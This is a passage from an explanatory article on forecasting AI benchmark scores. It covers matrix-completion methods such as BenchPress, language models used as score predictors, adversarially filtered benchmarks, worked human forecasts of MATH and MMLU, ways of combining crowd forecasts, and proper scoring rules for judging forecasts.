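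Two checks supported using rank 2. In the first, they hid some of the scores and filled them in with a standard completion method at different ranks. The error was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks, where the extra parameters start to fit noise. In the second, they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one's remaining scores from older models and some of its own scores. Rank 2 did best on the logit scale, while ranks 1 to 3 did about equally well on raw percentages.

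The other check used blocks of the table that have no gaps, where two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways.

The first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction. The second factor separates coding and long-document tests from competition mathematics and web search. Four of the five models at its coding end are versions of Claude, so it resembles the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found in its own data.

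BenchPress works in four steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to logits.
2. Standardize each benchmark by subtracting the average of its known values and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. Fit the formula below to the known cells.
4. Undo the standardization and convert the logits back to percentages.

The formula is

predicted value = g + p + q + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here g is the average of all known values, p is how far the model's average is from g, and q is the same for the benchmark. The factors u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. Alternating least squares chooses the factors that minimize

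Σ(actual value − predicted value)² + 0.1 × (sum of all squared factors)

where the first sum runs over the known cells. The second term penalizes large factors, which keeps a model with few scores near its average unless the evidence for something else is strong. Because step 2 already sets every benchmark's average to zero, g and q are zero too, and each model is in effect described by three numbers: p, u₁ and u₂.

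For example, suppose a benchmark's known logits have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If a model's offset p is 0.5 and its factors add 0.2, the predicted value is 0.7. The logit is then 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.7 = 1.24, which corresponds to a score of 78%.

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10 points when using each benchmark's average as the prediction. Some of the error comes from the data, since a different test setup alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

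Half of the predictions missed by more than the median error of 4.6 points, and the method's 90% intervals were about 27 points wide. The result seems stable. By August 2026 the table had grown to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and the median error was 4.4 points. On two other public collections of scores, the median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 and 7.0 points when each benchmark's median score was used as the prediction.

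### New models on existing benchmarks

In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025). For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores, and predicted the others. The table gives median errors in points for all 27 models and for the three with the most known scores.

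| Scores revealed | All 27 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

The 2.57 error figure is too low, because the calculation counts every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. A typical model in the test had 34 known scores. Ten of those were revealed and counted as zeros, so the median falls at about the 30th percentile of the errors on the scores that BenchPress had to predict. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 known scores, so its reported error of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of 11 real errors. The zeros matter much less for the three models in the table, which had 65 to 79 known scores each. Their errors with ten revealed scores were 4 to 6 points.

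Most of the gain comes from the first five results. One score shows roughly how capable a model is, but not which kinds of test it is good at.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a more general method, MatrixFormer. This neural network was trained on more than a million artificial tables and fills in a new table without further fitting. On an early version of the BenchPress table, with up to 15 scores revealed for each held-out model, its error was 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for a regression based on the correlations between benchmarks. The regression did about as badly as predicting each benchmark's average. On a complete table of MMLU subject scores, the regression was slightly better than MatrixFormer (0.27 against 0.29).

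MatrixFormer may therefore help most when a table is mostly empty. But Saha and colleagues did not compare it with the BenchPress method itself. They also chose the held-out models without regard to release date, so their test provides little evidence about forecasting.

### What makes a prediction reliable

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on the error, and eight clearly affected both of their error measures. Predictions were better for benchmarks with many known scores, benchmarks on which models score similarly, and benchmarks that correlate strongly with at least one other benchmark. They were also better for reasoning models, high-scoring models and models with many known scores. Finally, predictions were better when the table contained a very similar model and when it included recent models.

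Removing all benchmarks on the same topic, or all models from the same developer, had no clear effect. Scores on a mathematics test can help predict scores on a coding test if models have scored similarly on both. The researchers combined several of these influences with the amount of disagreement between prediction methods to identify the most trustworthy fifth of the predictions, which had a median error of 1.8 points.

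Scores on a new benchmark are hard to predict because few are known and the benchmark has no established correlation with any other test. Any correlations that do appear may be due to chance. In the BenchPress table, a test of paid office work (GDPval) and a test of web search (WideSearch) have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have taken both. With five models, two unrelated tests will show a correlation stronger than 0.88 about one time in twenty. A forecaster who compares a new benchmark with 132 others should therefore expect six or seven correlations stronger than 0.88 by chance alone.

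### A language model as the predictor

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores. The prompt for each score included the evaluated model's other known scores and the results of the five most similar models that had taken the target benchmark. One version of the prompt used real names, and the other used labels such as "Benchmark A".

| Predictor | Names visible | Median error in points |
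|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | No | 4.63 |

Without model and benchmark names, GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress, at a much higher cost. With names, it was better by more than a point. It may have used its knowledge that a certain model is strong at coding and that a certain benchmark tests coding. Or it may simply have remembered the scores, since many of the hidden results had been public for months or years.

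Experiments with a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, help to separate the two. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave it a few sample questions from a benchmark and asked it to estimate how well AI systems would score. Given only the systems' names, it put 81.7% of pairs in the right order. Adding the developer, release date and other details raised this only to 82.0%. A simple regression on features such as size, version number and release date got 74.4%, so Claude was using more than the clues in the names.

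Much of this advantage depended on information that was already public when developers trained Claude. On a table of scores from Epoch AI, Claude ordered 16 percentage points more pairs correctly than a ranking by release date did, but only 8 points more for systems released after its training data ended. The regression on names lost about as much, so part of the drop is probably due to newer systems being harder to rank rather than to memory. The remaining lead came from placing Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems above those of other developers. Within each of those two groups, Claude did no better than release date. On eight benchmarks released after the training data ended, its lead was 2 points, with a 90% interval from −1 to 6.

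So the gain from names is probably a mixture of knowledge and memory, and both depend on a public record, which a future model doesn't have yet. GPT-5.5's error of 3.5 points is therefore a fair guide to how well it fills gaps in a table of known models, but not to how well it forecasts. A backtest of a language model as a forecaster should use only results published after its training data ended, and should restrict its web access.

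### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

All these error rates describe tasks that are easier than the one most forecasters face.

| Task | Closest test | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing score of a known model | BenchPress with half of each model's scores hidden | 4.6 points |
| New model on an existing benchmark | BenchPress on 27 new models, five scores revealed for each | 4.8 points |
| Future model on a new benchmark | No direct test of BenchPress | Unknown |

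A developer can run five cheap tests on a new model and predict its other benchmark scores, but this method can't forecast next year's frontier score because the model that will set the record has no scores yet. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that observational scaling laws are better suited to predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

The 27-model test probably contains no new benchmarks either, because it leaves out any score that BenchPress can't predict, including scores on a benchmark that no earlier model has taken.

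### A benchmark with no scores at all

In the invented table, if A and B had no scores on the new test, the models' numbers would still be 1, 1.5 and 2, but the test's number could be anything. A value of 5 would give C a score of 10% and a value of 40 would give it 80%, and both would fit the known cells equally well. More results on older tests would not help, because they don't show how hard the new one is. BenchPress also needs the benchmark's average and standard deviation to convert its predictions back into percentages.

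Forecasters have to guess a new benchmark's difficulty or estimate it from a few real results. Guessing leaves a wide range of possible scores. If the frontier model is at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the benchmark has a slope of 0.1, a difficulty of 160 implies a score of 65%, and a difficulty of 190 implies 8%.

Language models can predict scores on a new benchmark from a written description of it. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and described each test without giving its name or any scores. GPT-5's predictions for results published in 2025 had an average error of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for guessing the overall average every time. Its error was almost the same for results from the paper that introduced the dataset (15.1 points) as for results on older datasets (14.7).

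Memorized results don't seem to explain this success. GPT-5's average error was 15.0 points on 79 results from new papers, compared with 25.5 points when the overall average was used as the prediction. In a small pilot, seven PhD students made 140 predictions from the same kind of description. Their average error was 19.6 points, only about 2 points lower than always guessing the mean.

An error of 15 points is still large, and it applies to two well-known models, not to future ones. The descriptions also came from finished papers, which give more detail than a forecaster would have about a test in preparation. Park and colleagues recommend such predictions only for rough decisions, such as which of several possible tests to build.

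Real answers soon become more useful than a guess. Shan and colleagues found that Claude's estimate for a system was about as accurate as four to eight of that system's own graded answers. They combine the two sources like this:

m = 0.5 + 0.75(q − 0.5)

prediction = (number correct + 4m) / (number of answers + 4)

Here q is the language model's estimate, and m is that estimate moved a quarter of the way towards 50%. If q is 70%, m is 65%. If the system then gets 3 of its first 10 questions right, the prediction falls to (3 + 4 × 0.65) / 14 = 40%. After about seven answers, the starting estimate made almost no difference to the error. A forecaster who can get the questions should therefore run some of them on current models before spending much time improving the starting estimate.

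Full results from several models help predictions even more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known scores each, hid most of the scores, and measured how predictions improved as they revealed more.

| Scores revealed on the benchmark | Median error | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 32 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 25 points |
| 15 | 4.9 points | 23 points |
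| 20 | 4.7 points | 23 points |

Five results are enough for a useful prediction, and results beyond the tenth add little. But predicting scores is harder for a newly released benchmark than it was in this test. The 23 benchmarks were all popular, and the models whose scores were predicted had results on many other benchmarks. A new benchmark's first scores also come from current models, while the forecast is for stronger ones.

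The forecaster can use a capability index to predict a future record from those first scores. The seed models should differ widely in capability. If they all have about the same index value, their scores show how hard the test is for models like them, but not how quickly scores will rise as models improve.

### Tests built to defeat current models

Designers make many new benchmarks hard on purpose by testing candidate questions on leading models and discarding the ones the models answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam used this method. The filtering breaks the link between a model's score on the new benchmark and its scores on other benchmarks.

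Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions, and two equally capable models would each answer 400 correctly, including 300 that both get right. The designer tests the questions on the first model only and removes the 400 it answers correctly. On the remaining 600 questions, that model scores 0% and the other scores 100 / 600 = 17%. Matrix completion would predict equal scores, because the two models do equally well on every other test. If the only published result is the 0%, the forecast for later models will be too low, and their first scores will look like sudden progress even if they are no more capable than the first model.

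Scores near zero make a new benchmark's difficulty hard to estimate, even without filtering. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer can raise a score from 1% to 2%, which increases the logit by 0.70, about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a lucky guess can change the estimate considerably. Designers may also want to measure a skill that older tests miss, in which case no combination of the existing columns will predict the new one well. In the BenchPress table, the typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest neighbour, but for one set of safety tests it is only 0.62.

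There is some evidence that scores on hard tests are difficult to predict from the tests' descriptions. When Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors, 13 involved questions that designers had filtered or written to trick models. That count doesn't prove much by itself, because it depends on how common such tests were in the whole collection. A more frequent mistake, found in 34 of the 100 cases, was that GPT-5 predicted a score too close to the one expected from guessing.

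Filtering makes a benchmark unpredictable only temporarily. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict all the others, Humanity's Last Exam was one of them. By then, many models had been tested on it, including some that its makers had not used to filter questions. Filtered benchmarks are hardest to predict in the first months after release, when people most want a forecast.

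A forecaster can reduce the problem by finding out which models the designers used to filter questions and leaving those models' scores out of the fit. If no other scores are available, the forecaster should allow for a much higher score than the fit implies, because the published results understate what equally capable models can already do.

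## How people arrive at a forecast

A careful judgmental forecast usually combines several rough estimates, and some of them come from simple formulas. Judgment goes into choosing the formulas, deciding how far to trust each result and estimating whatever the formulas leave out. The usual steps are:

1. Work out how fast the record has been rising, and how scores on similar benchmarks developed after reaching the same stage.
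2. List the improvements that could raise the score before the deadline, with a size in points for each.
3. Estimate the chance that nobody publishes a better result in time.
4. Draw up a first distribution and compare it with other people's forecasts.
5. Settle on a final distribution, including its tails.

Step 1 is possible even for a benchmark with almost no history. A reader of *AI forecasting one year in*, a review of the Berkeley contest, suggested looking at how quickly scores rose on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight, but anyone could have looked up the LAMBADA scores before forecasting MATH in 2021.

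### The MATH forecast of July 2022

In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose group had commissioned the original forecasts, published a new forecast of what the best MATH score would be on 30 June 2023, along with the reasoning behind it. Minerva had just set the record of 50.3%. The group spent about an hour listing considerations, looking up figures, making first forecasts and revising them after discussion.

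The record on MATH had risen by 43.4 points since March 2021, to 50.3%, which Steinhardt rounded to 2.9 points a month. Another year at that pace would give 50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%. Steinhardt expected progress to slow, because progress on older benchmarks had often been one huge gain followed by smaller ones. Steinhardt guessed that scores would rise at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 50.3 + 0.6 × 34.8 = 71%. The forecast depends heavily on that guess. At 40% of the pace it would have been 64%, and at 80% it would have been 78%.

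The group also listed possible improvements to Minerva.

| Improvement | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|
| Better selection among many attempted solutions | 8, possibly 25 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 |
| A better-trained base model | 4 |
| Better step-by-step prompting | 3 to 5, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | about 2 |

Some of these estimated gains were based on evidence. Minerva attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer. For a smaller version, at least 68% of problems had a correct solution among 256 attempts, so a perfect way of picking the right attempt would gain at least 25 points over choosing the most common answer. The estimate for a better-trained base model came from a rough calculation. Better training was worth about as much as a fourfold increase in model size, and an 8.7-fold increase had added 7 points, so a fourfold increase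 should add 7 × ln 4 / ln 8.7 = 4.5 points. The estimate of 5 points for more mathematical text came from intuition.

The lower figures add up to about 22 points, but Steinhardt didn't just add them, since some improvements might never happen and others might be larger. The overall estimate was a median gain of 21 points, which again gives 71%, with a 25th percentile of 14 points and an 80th of 28. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people made both estimates in the same hour.

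The estimate also assumed that a large organization would try to beat Minerva. Steinhardt estimated the chance of a year without progress using a Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently at a steady average rate λ, so the chance of no events in a year is e^(−λ). Six major language model papers in three and a half years gave λ = 1.7 and an 18% chance of none in the next year. A guessed rate of 1.1 mathematics papers a year gave a 33% chance of none.

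If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 0.18 × 0.33 = 6%. Steinhardt raised it to 12%, because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other, and because a new model might not use Minerva's methods or report a MATH score. The choice of period also mattered here. Three of the six papers had appeared in the past year, and at that rate the chance of no new language model paper would be only 5%.

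A 12% chance of almost no progress lowers the median. Half of the total probability must lie below the median, and this chance supplies 12 percentage points of it, so the other 38 must come from the remaining 88. This puts the median at the 43rd percentile of the list-based estimate, which is a gain of about 19 points, or a score of 69%. Steinhardt made the adjustment by feel and also considered adjusting upward for having underestimated progress before. Steinhardt's first median stayed at 71%. The 12th percentile was 55% because there was a 12% chance that the score would rise by 5 points or less.

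Finally, Steinhardt compared his forecast with those of two crowds. The median was 74% on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and 64.1% on Hypermind, the platform that ran the paid contest. He moved toward Metaculus, raising his median to 73% and his 80th percentile from 80% to 84%. Giving both crowds equal weight would have lowered his forecast, bringing it closer to the eventual result of 69.6%.

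### The MMLU forecast

The MMLU trend forecasts started from a score no model had reached. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, out of 57 in total, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model with the strengths of both would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points over Chinchilla and score 74.2%. Steinhardt thought there was a 65% chance that someone would combine the two.

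Past progress ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 points a month, depending on the period, and Steinhardt chose 1.2. A year at that pace adds 14.4 points, which raises the score from 74.2% to 89%. At three-quarters of that pace, the forecast is 85%. Starting from the actual record instead of 74.2% would have given 82% and 78%, respectively. Adding a separate gain for Minerva's methods may also count some progress twice, because the trend already includes earlier improvements of the same kind.

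Steinhardt estimated that other known improvements would add about 5 points, for a score of 79%. He leaned toward 83%, between that figure and 85%, then subtracted a point for the 18% chance of a year without a major new language model. His final median was 82%, and his 75th percentile was 89%, the score expected if the trend did not slow. The Metaculus forecast was similar, so he made no further change. Hypermind's median of 72.5% seemed too low to him. The actual score was 86.4%.

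| Step | MATH | MMLU | How Steinhardt got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pace continues | 85.1% | 89% | Arithmetic, but with a judged pace and starting score for MMLU |
| Pace slows | 71% | 85% | Arithmetic with a judged slowdown |
| List of improvements | 71% | 79% | Mostly judgment |
| Chance of no major progress | 12% | 18% | Poisson formula, adjusted by hand for MATH |
| Final median | 73% | 82% | Judgment |

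### Information that a curve leaves out

Human forecasters can consider a model that exists but has no score yet, which a curve fitted to past scores can't do. OpenAI announced o3 while a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 was open, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that later respondents were generally more optimistic about progress. A few people even know scores before they are published. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), one contest participant said they had known GPT-4's MMLU result months before the public and had not forecast it.

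People can also examine a model's mistakes and consider what each test measures. Steinhardt's group estimated that about 30% of Minerva's remaining errors were calculation errors, which were probably easy to fix and would add 15 points if corrected. The group expected general improvements in language models to raise MMLU scores because the test covers many subjects, while MATH scores could rise a lot from work aimed at mathematics.

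Developers' incentives are relevant but hard to judge. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, some respondents expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because developers tune their models for it. The median forecast was 7 points too high. Many expected developers to hide high scores on Cybench, and the median forecast for that benchmark was too low. Both arguments were reasonable but probably made the forecasts worse.

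### Combining several forecasters

Averaging forecasts works best when some are too high and others too low. If two people forecast 60% and 80% and the score is 72%, they miss by 12 and 8 points, but their average misses by 2. *Forecasting* (2020) explains that the error of the average forecast is never larger than the forecasters' average error.

Combining whole distributions is harder, because the choice of method affects the tails. Suppose three forecasters give bell curves with medians of 60%, 65% and 85%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. One method averages the probabilities they give to each outcome. Another averages the scores they predict at each percentile, so the combined 90th percentile is the average of the three 90th percentiles. A third takes the middle of the three scores at each percentile.

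| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of a score above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 57% | 66% | 88% | 28% |
| Average the percentiles | 64% | 70% | 76% | 2% |
| Take the median | 59% | 65% | 71% | 0.1% |

The optimist thinks a score above 80% is likely. Averaging the probabilities gives that view a third of the weight, while taking the median almost eliminates it. Eliminating it is a serious loss if the optimist knows something the others don't, but an advantage if the optimist is simply careless.

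Studies disagree on whether averaging probabilities or averaging percentiles gives better forecasts. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) cites work on economic surveys that favors averaging percentiles, and several studies of expert judgment in which averaging probabilities was clearly more accurate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) explains that averaging probabilities widens the combined forecast, which helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. AI benchmark forecasts are often too narrow, so averaging probabilities is probably the safer default.

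According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey for the end of 2025 used only the median of the respondents' median forecasts. That single number leaves out how likely respondents thought extreme outcomes were. The spread of their medians shows how much they disagreed, which can be much less than how uncertain each of them was.

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a certain outcome happens, and the price serves as a probability. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* divided the possible scores for the end of 2026 into ranges. In February 2026, the prices implied a median of about 64% and a 4% chance of at least 90%. Errors in such small probabilities are hard for a market to correct. If the true chance were 1%, a trader betting against the top range would pay 96 for a 99% chance of receiving 100, an expected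 profit of about 3% for tying up the money until the end of the year.

Tournaments with discussion let forecasters exchange information before anyone combines their forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters (generalists with strong records) initially put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at only 55%, having failed to anticipate Minerva. Their later forecasts were much higher, and one participant cited the Berkeley contest as a warning against underestimating progress. But discussion can also produce herding, as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes. If everyone adopts the same view, even averaging their probabilities can't restore the lost tails of the distribution.

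The best comparison of prediction markets and polls comes from geopolitics. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts, but polls of teams did best when an algorithm gave more weight to skilled forecasters, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd prediction systems*, found that small, elite crowds beat larger ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends similar weighting for AI, based on questions that resolve within six to 24 months.

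The choice of forecasters can matter more than how their forecasts are combined. On the FrontierMath question for the end of 2025, the survey's median was 40%, while 15 forecasters in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* had a median of 65.7%. Part of the gap may be because some survey respondents answered before the o3 announcement.

### Common weaknesses

Forecasters tend to stay too close to the numbers they see. In *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017) describe a well-established tendency to underestimate the future values of a rising series. Researchers explain that people start from recent values and adjust too little. Hypermind displayed the current scores, and the participant who had known GPT-4's result suspected that this led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores.

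An outdated starting score adds to a forecast's error. The 2025 survey listed the Cybench record as 35% because its organizers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved the eventual error.

People also make their intervals too narrow. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, 90% of participants' ranges should have contained the true value, but only 30% to 35% did. Expertise helps only partly. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, fewer than half of COVID-19 pandemic outcomes fell within experts' 75% intervals, though laypeople did worse.

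For Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), ten forecasters put the middle half of their probability between 90.5% and 96.9%. That range is about 6 points wide, although the deadline was more than ten months away and the test's ceiling was uncertain. The final score was 80.9%. Forecasting software can also make ranges too narrow. Hypermind limited the standard deviation (SD) of a forecast, and Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???"

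A list of improvements covers only what the forecaster thinks of. In the 2023 review, Steinhardt found that the MATH list had left out the extra training data that usually comes with a larger model, and the possibility that a new model could be worse in some respects. The model that set the next record had trained on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. Steinhardt roughly estimated that the extra general data added 2 points and the smaller amount of mathematical text took away 1, so the omissions nearly cancelled out. Omissions may not offset each other in other forecasts, so a forecaster should add an "other" line to the list, sized by what earlier lists missed.

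## Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a fitted curve misses a benchmark's final score by 3 points and a crowd misses it by 10. This is evidence for the curve only if both forecasts used the same information, both predicted the same quantity, and nobody picked the curve after seeing the result. Even then, it is a single result, and further benchmarks from the same year add less evidence than one might expect.

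### The same information and the same answer

Statistical and human forecasts need the same cutoff date, the last day on which new information may enter a forecast. The survey for the end of 2025 had no such date in practice. Epoch AI found that the survey's median FrontierMath forecast from before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the final score, while the median from after it was about 10% too high. A curve that included o3's score could therefore beat the early group without being a better method. The AI Futures Project separately ranks the 138 people who forecast before o3 and the 275 who forecast after it.

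A curve fitted after the cutoff date must also use only the scores that were public on that date. Testers sometimes run an old model months after its release, and a table that lists the result under the release date makes it look as though forecasters could have seen it. Revised figures cause a similar problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from finance. Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original numbers. Using a revised figure for FrontierMath would mean giving a curve for the end of 2025 a ceiling of 57%, which nobody knew until the 2026 audit. In their backtest, Pimpale and colleagues recalculated the principal component at each step from earlier data only, and left out the benchmark they were predicting.

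Language models are especially hard to backtest because they may have seen the outcome in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) aims to estimate how much this makes a backtest understate a model's true error. The usual remedy is to test only on results from after the training data ended, but the cutoff dates that developers state are not always accurate. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting on 15 November 2023. It failed to identify the meeting until they told it that its cutoff was November, and then it gave the right date. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test result. Limiting web searches by date can also leak outcomes, because pages such as leaderboards often change while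 their listed date stays the same.

Both forecasts must predict the same tester's score. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% in 16 runs. A curve fitted to one tester's scores could therefore start 10 points off when used to predict the other's.

Finally, both sides have to forecast every question. A curve fitter may want to drop benchmarks with only one or two records, where the fit looks poor, but those are often the hardest questions for the crowd too. The rule should cover these cases, for example by using the persistence forecast. Crowd forecasts also have gaps. Only 149 of the 380 people who forecast RE-Bench in the 2025 survey gave a valid interval, and they may not have been typical.

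### Choosing a curve after the fact

Someone who already knows the answer can make curve fitting look very accurate. Suppose the record score on a benchmark, measured every six months, was 10%, 22%, 38%, 46% and 50%, and the task is to predict the record one year after the last measurement. The table gives the least-squares forecasts.

| Curve | All five records | Last three records |
|---|---|---|
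| Straight line | 75% | 63% |
| Logit line, ceiling 100% | 80% | 63% |
| Logit line, ceiling 80% | 71% | 61% |
| Sigmoid with a free ceiling | 51% | 52% |

The eight forecasts range from 51% to 80%, and most are defensible. Using every record is the obvious default, but recent records are a better guide if the pace has changed, and a ceiling of 80% would make sense if a fifth of the items were faulty. For any final score between 50% and 84%, at least one forecast is within 5 points, so an analyst could favor the curve by reporting the closest forecast or favor the crowd by reporting the worst.

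Crowd forecasts can be cherry-picked in the same way. An evaluator can use the mean or the median, count everyone or only the experts, or compare the curve with whichever of 413 respondents happened to rank first.

For a fair comparison, the extrapolation rule should be written down before the outcome is known, including the curve, the window, the ceiling, the kind of date and the method for calculating the interval. For old questions, whose outcomes are already known, the best substitute is to apply one simple rule to all the benchmarks and show how other reasonable rules would have done.

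Zhu (2026) followed this practice in *One Capability or Many?*, a study of how benchmarks relate to each other. In the plan, Zhu predicted that removing the effect of release dates would lower the main factor's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and Zhu reported the prediction as not met. If Zhu had counted each base model once, instead of counting each of its settings separately, the drop would have been 24.1 points and the prediction would have been met.

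A forecaster can choose a rule by backtest, but the winning rule's backtest error will then understate its true error. Suppose six rules are equally good, and chance shifts each one's measured error independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the rule with the lowest measured error will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. Its error on a later period, not used to choose it, is a fairer measure.

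### Measuring the error

The simplest measure is the absolute error, the distance in points between the median forecast and the final score. Measuring this distance on the logit scale instead gives more weight to misses near 0% and 100%. The two measures can produce different winners, as in this invented contest on two benchmarks.

| | Curve | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast where the final score was 60% | 68% | 62% |
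| Forecast where the final score was 97% | 96% | 92% |
| Average error in points | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Average error in logits | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The crowd's forecasts are more accurate than the curve's when error is measured in percentage points, but less accurate when it is measured in logits, because a forecast of 92% implies nearly three times as many wrong answers as the model gave.

Both measures ignore the forecaster's interval. A scoring rule grades the whole distribution, and it is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, describe two popular ones, the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

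log score = −ln f(y)

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here y is the final score, f(y) is the forecast's probability density at y, and F(x) is the forecast probability of a score of x or less. The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better on both measures. The CRPS is in points, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

For a bell curve with median μ and standard deviation σ, and with z = (y − μ)/σ, the formulas become

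log score = ln(σ√(2π)) + z²/2

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Suppose the final score is 72%.

| | Curve | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 66% | 65% |
| Standard deviation | 2 points | 7 points |
| 80% interval | 63% to 69% | 56% to 74% |
| Absolute error | 6 points | 7 points |
| Log score | 6.1 | 3.4 |
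| CRPS | 4.9 | 4.2 |

The curve's median is closer to the result, but the curve scores worse under both scoring rules because its interval is far too narrow. The result is three standard deviations from the curve's median (z = 3) and one from the crowd's. The curve's log score is 1.6 + 4.5 = 6.1, and the crowd's is 2.9 + 0.5 = 3.4. The difference of about 2.7 means the crowd's forecast gave a score close to 72% about 16 times the probability that the curve's forecast did.

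The two rules don't always agree. If the crowd's median had been 63%, it would still have won on the log score, by 3.7 to 6.1, but lost on the CRPS, by 5.7 to 4.9. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) shows that proper rules can rank two forecasts differently when neither is perfect. The log score depends only on the density at the actual result, so it penalizes a confident miss severely, while the CRPS penalty grows more gradually with the forecast's distance from the result.

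Du prefers the log score, partly because the CRPS can be better for a result the forecaster considered almost impossible than for one they considered likely. Suppose a forecaster expects either a small improvement, to about 50%, or a breakthrough, to about 80%, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 3 points around each. A result of 65% gets a CRPS of 6.7, while a result of 50% gets 7.9 (lower is better). Du also proves that converting the forecasts to another scale, such as from percentages to logits, doesn't change the difference between two log scores, so the analyst can use either scale. With the CRPS, the conversion can change which forecast scores better.

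The log score needs a full distribution, but many surveys publish only a median. A frontier score also has a real chance of not changing at all, which a smooth density can't represent. One solution is to divide the scale into one-point ranges and score each forecast by the probability it gave to the range containing the result. A persistence forecast still gets an infinitely bad score if the record moves out of its range, so it is easier to compare using the CRPS.

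Averages over several benchmarks also need care. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that average CRPS values can produce unintuitive rankings. One benchmark with a CRPS of 20 points counts as much as ten benchmarks with a CRPS of 2, so a single volatile benchmark can determine which forecasts rank higher. Publishing the result for each benchmark lets readers see when this has happened.

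### How many questions five benchmarks are worth

Benchmarks that resolve in the same year are not independent tests of a forecasting method, because a handful of model releases sets the records on all of them. If one developer releases an unexpectedly strong model in November, cautious forecasts will probably be too low on coding, mathematics and computer use alike.

The effective number of questions is

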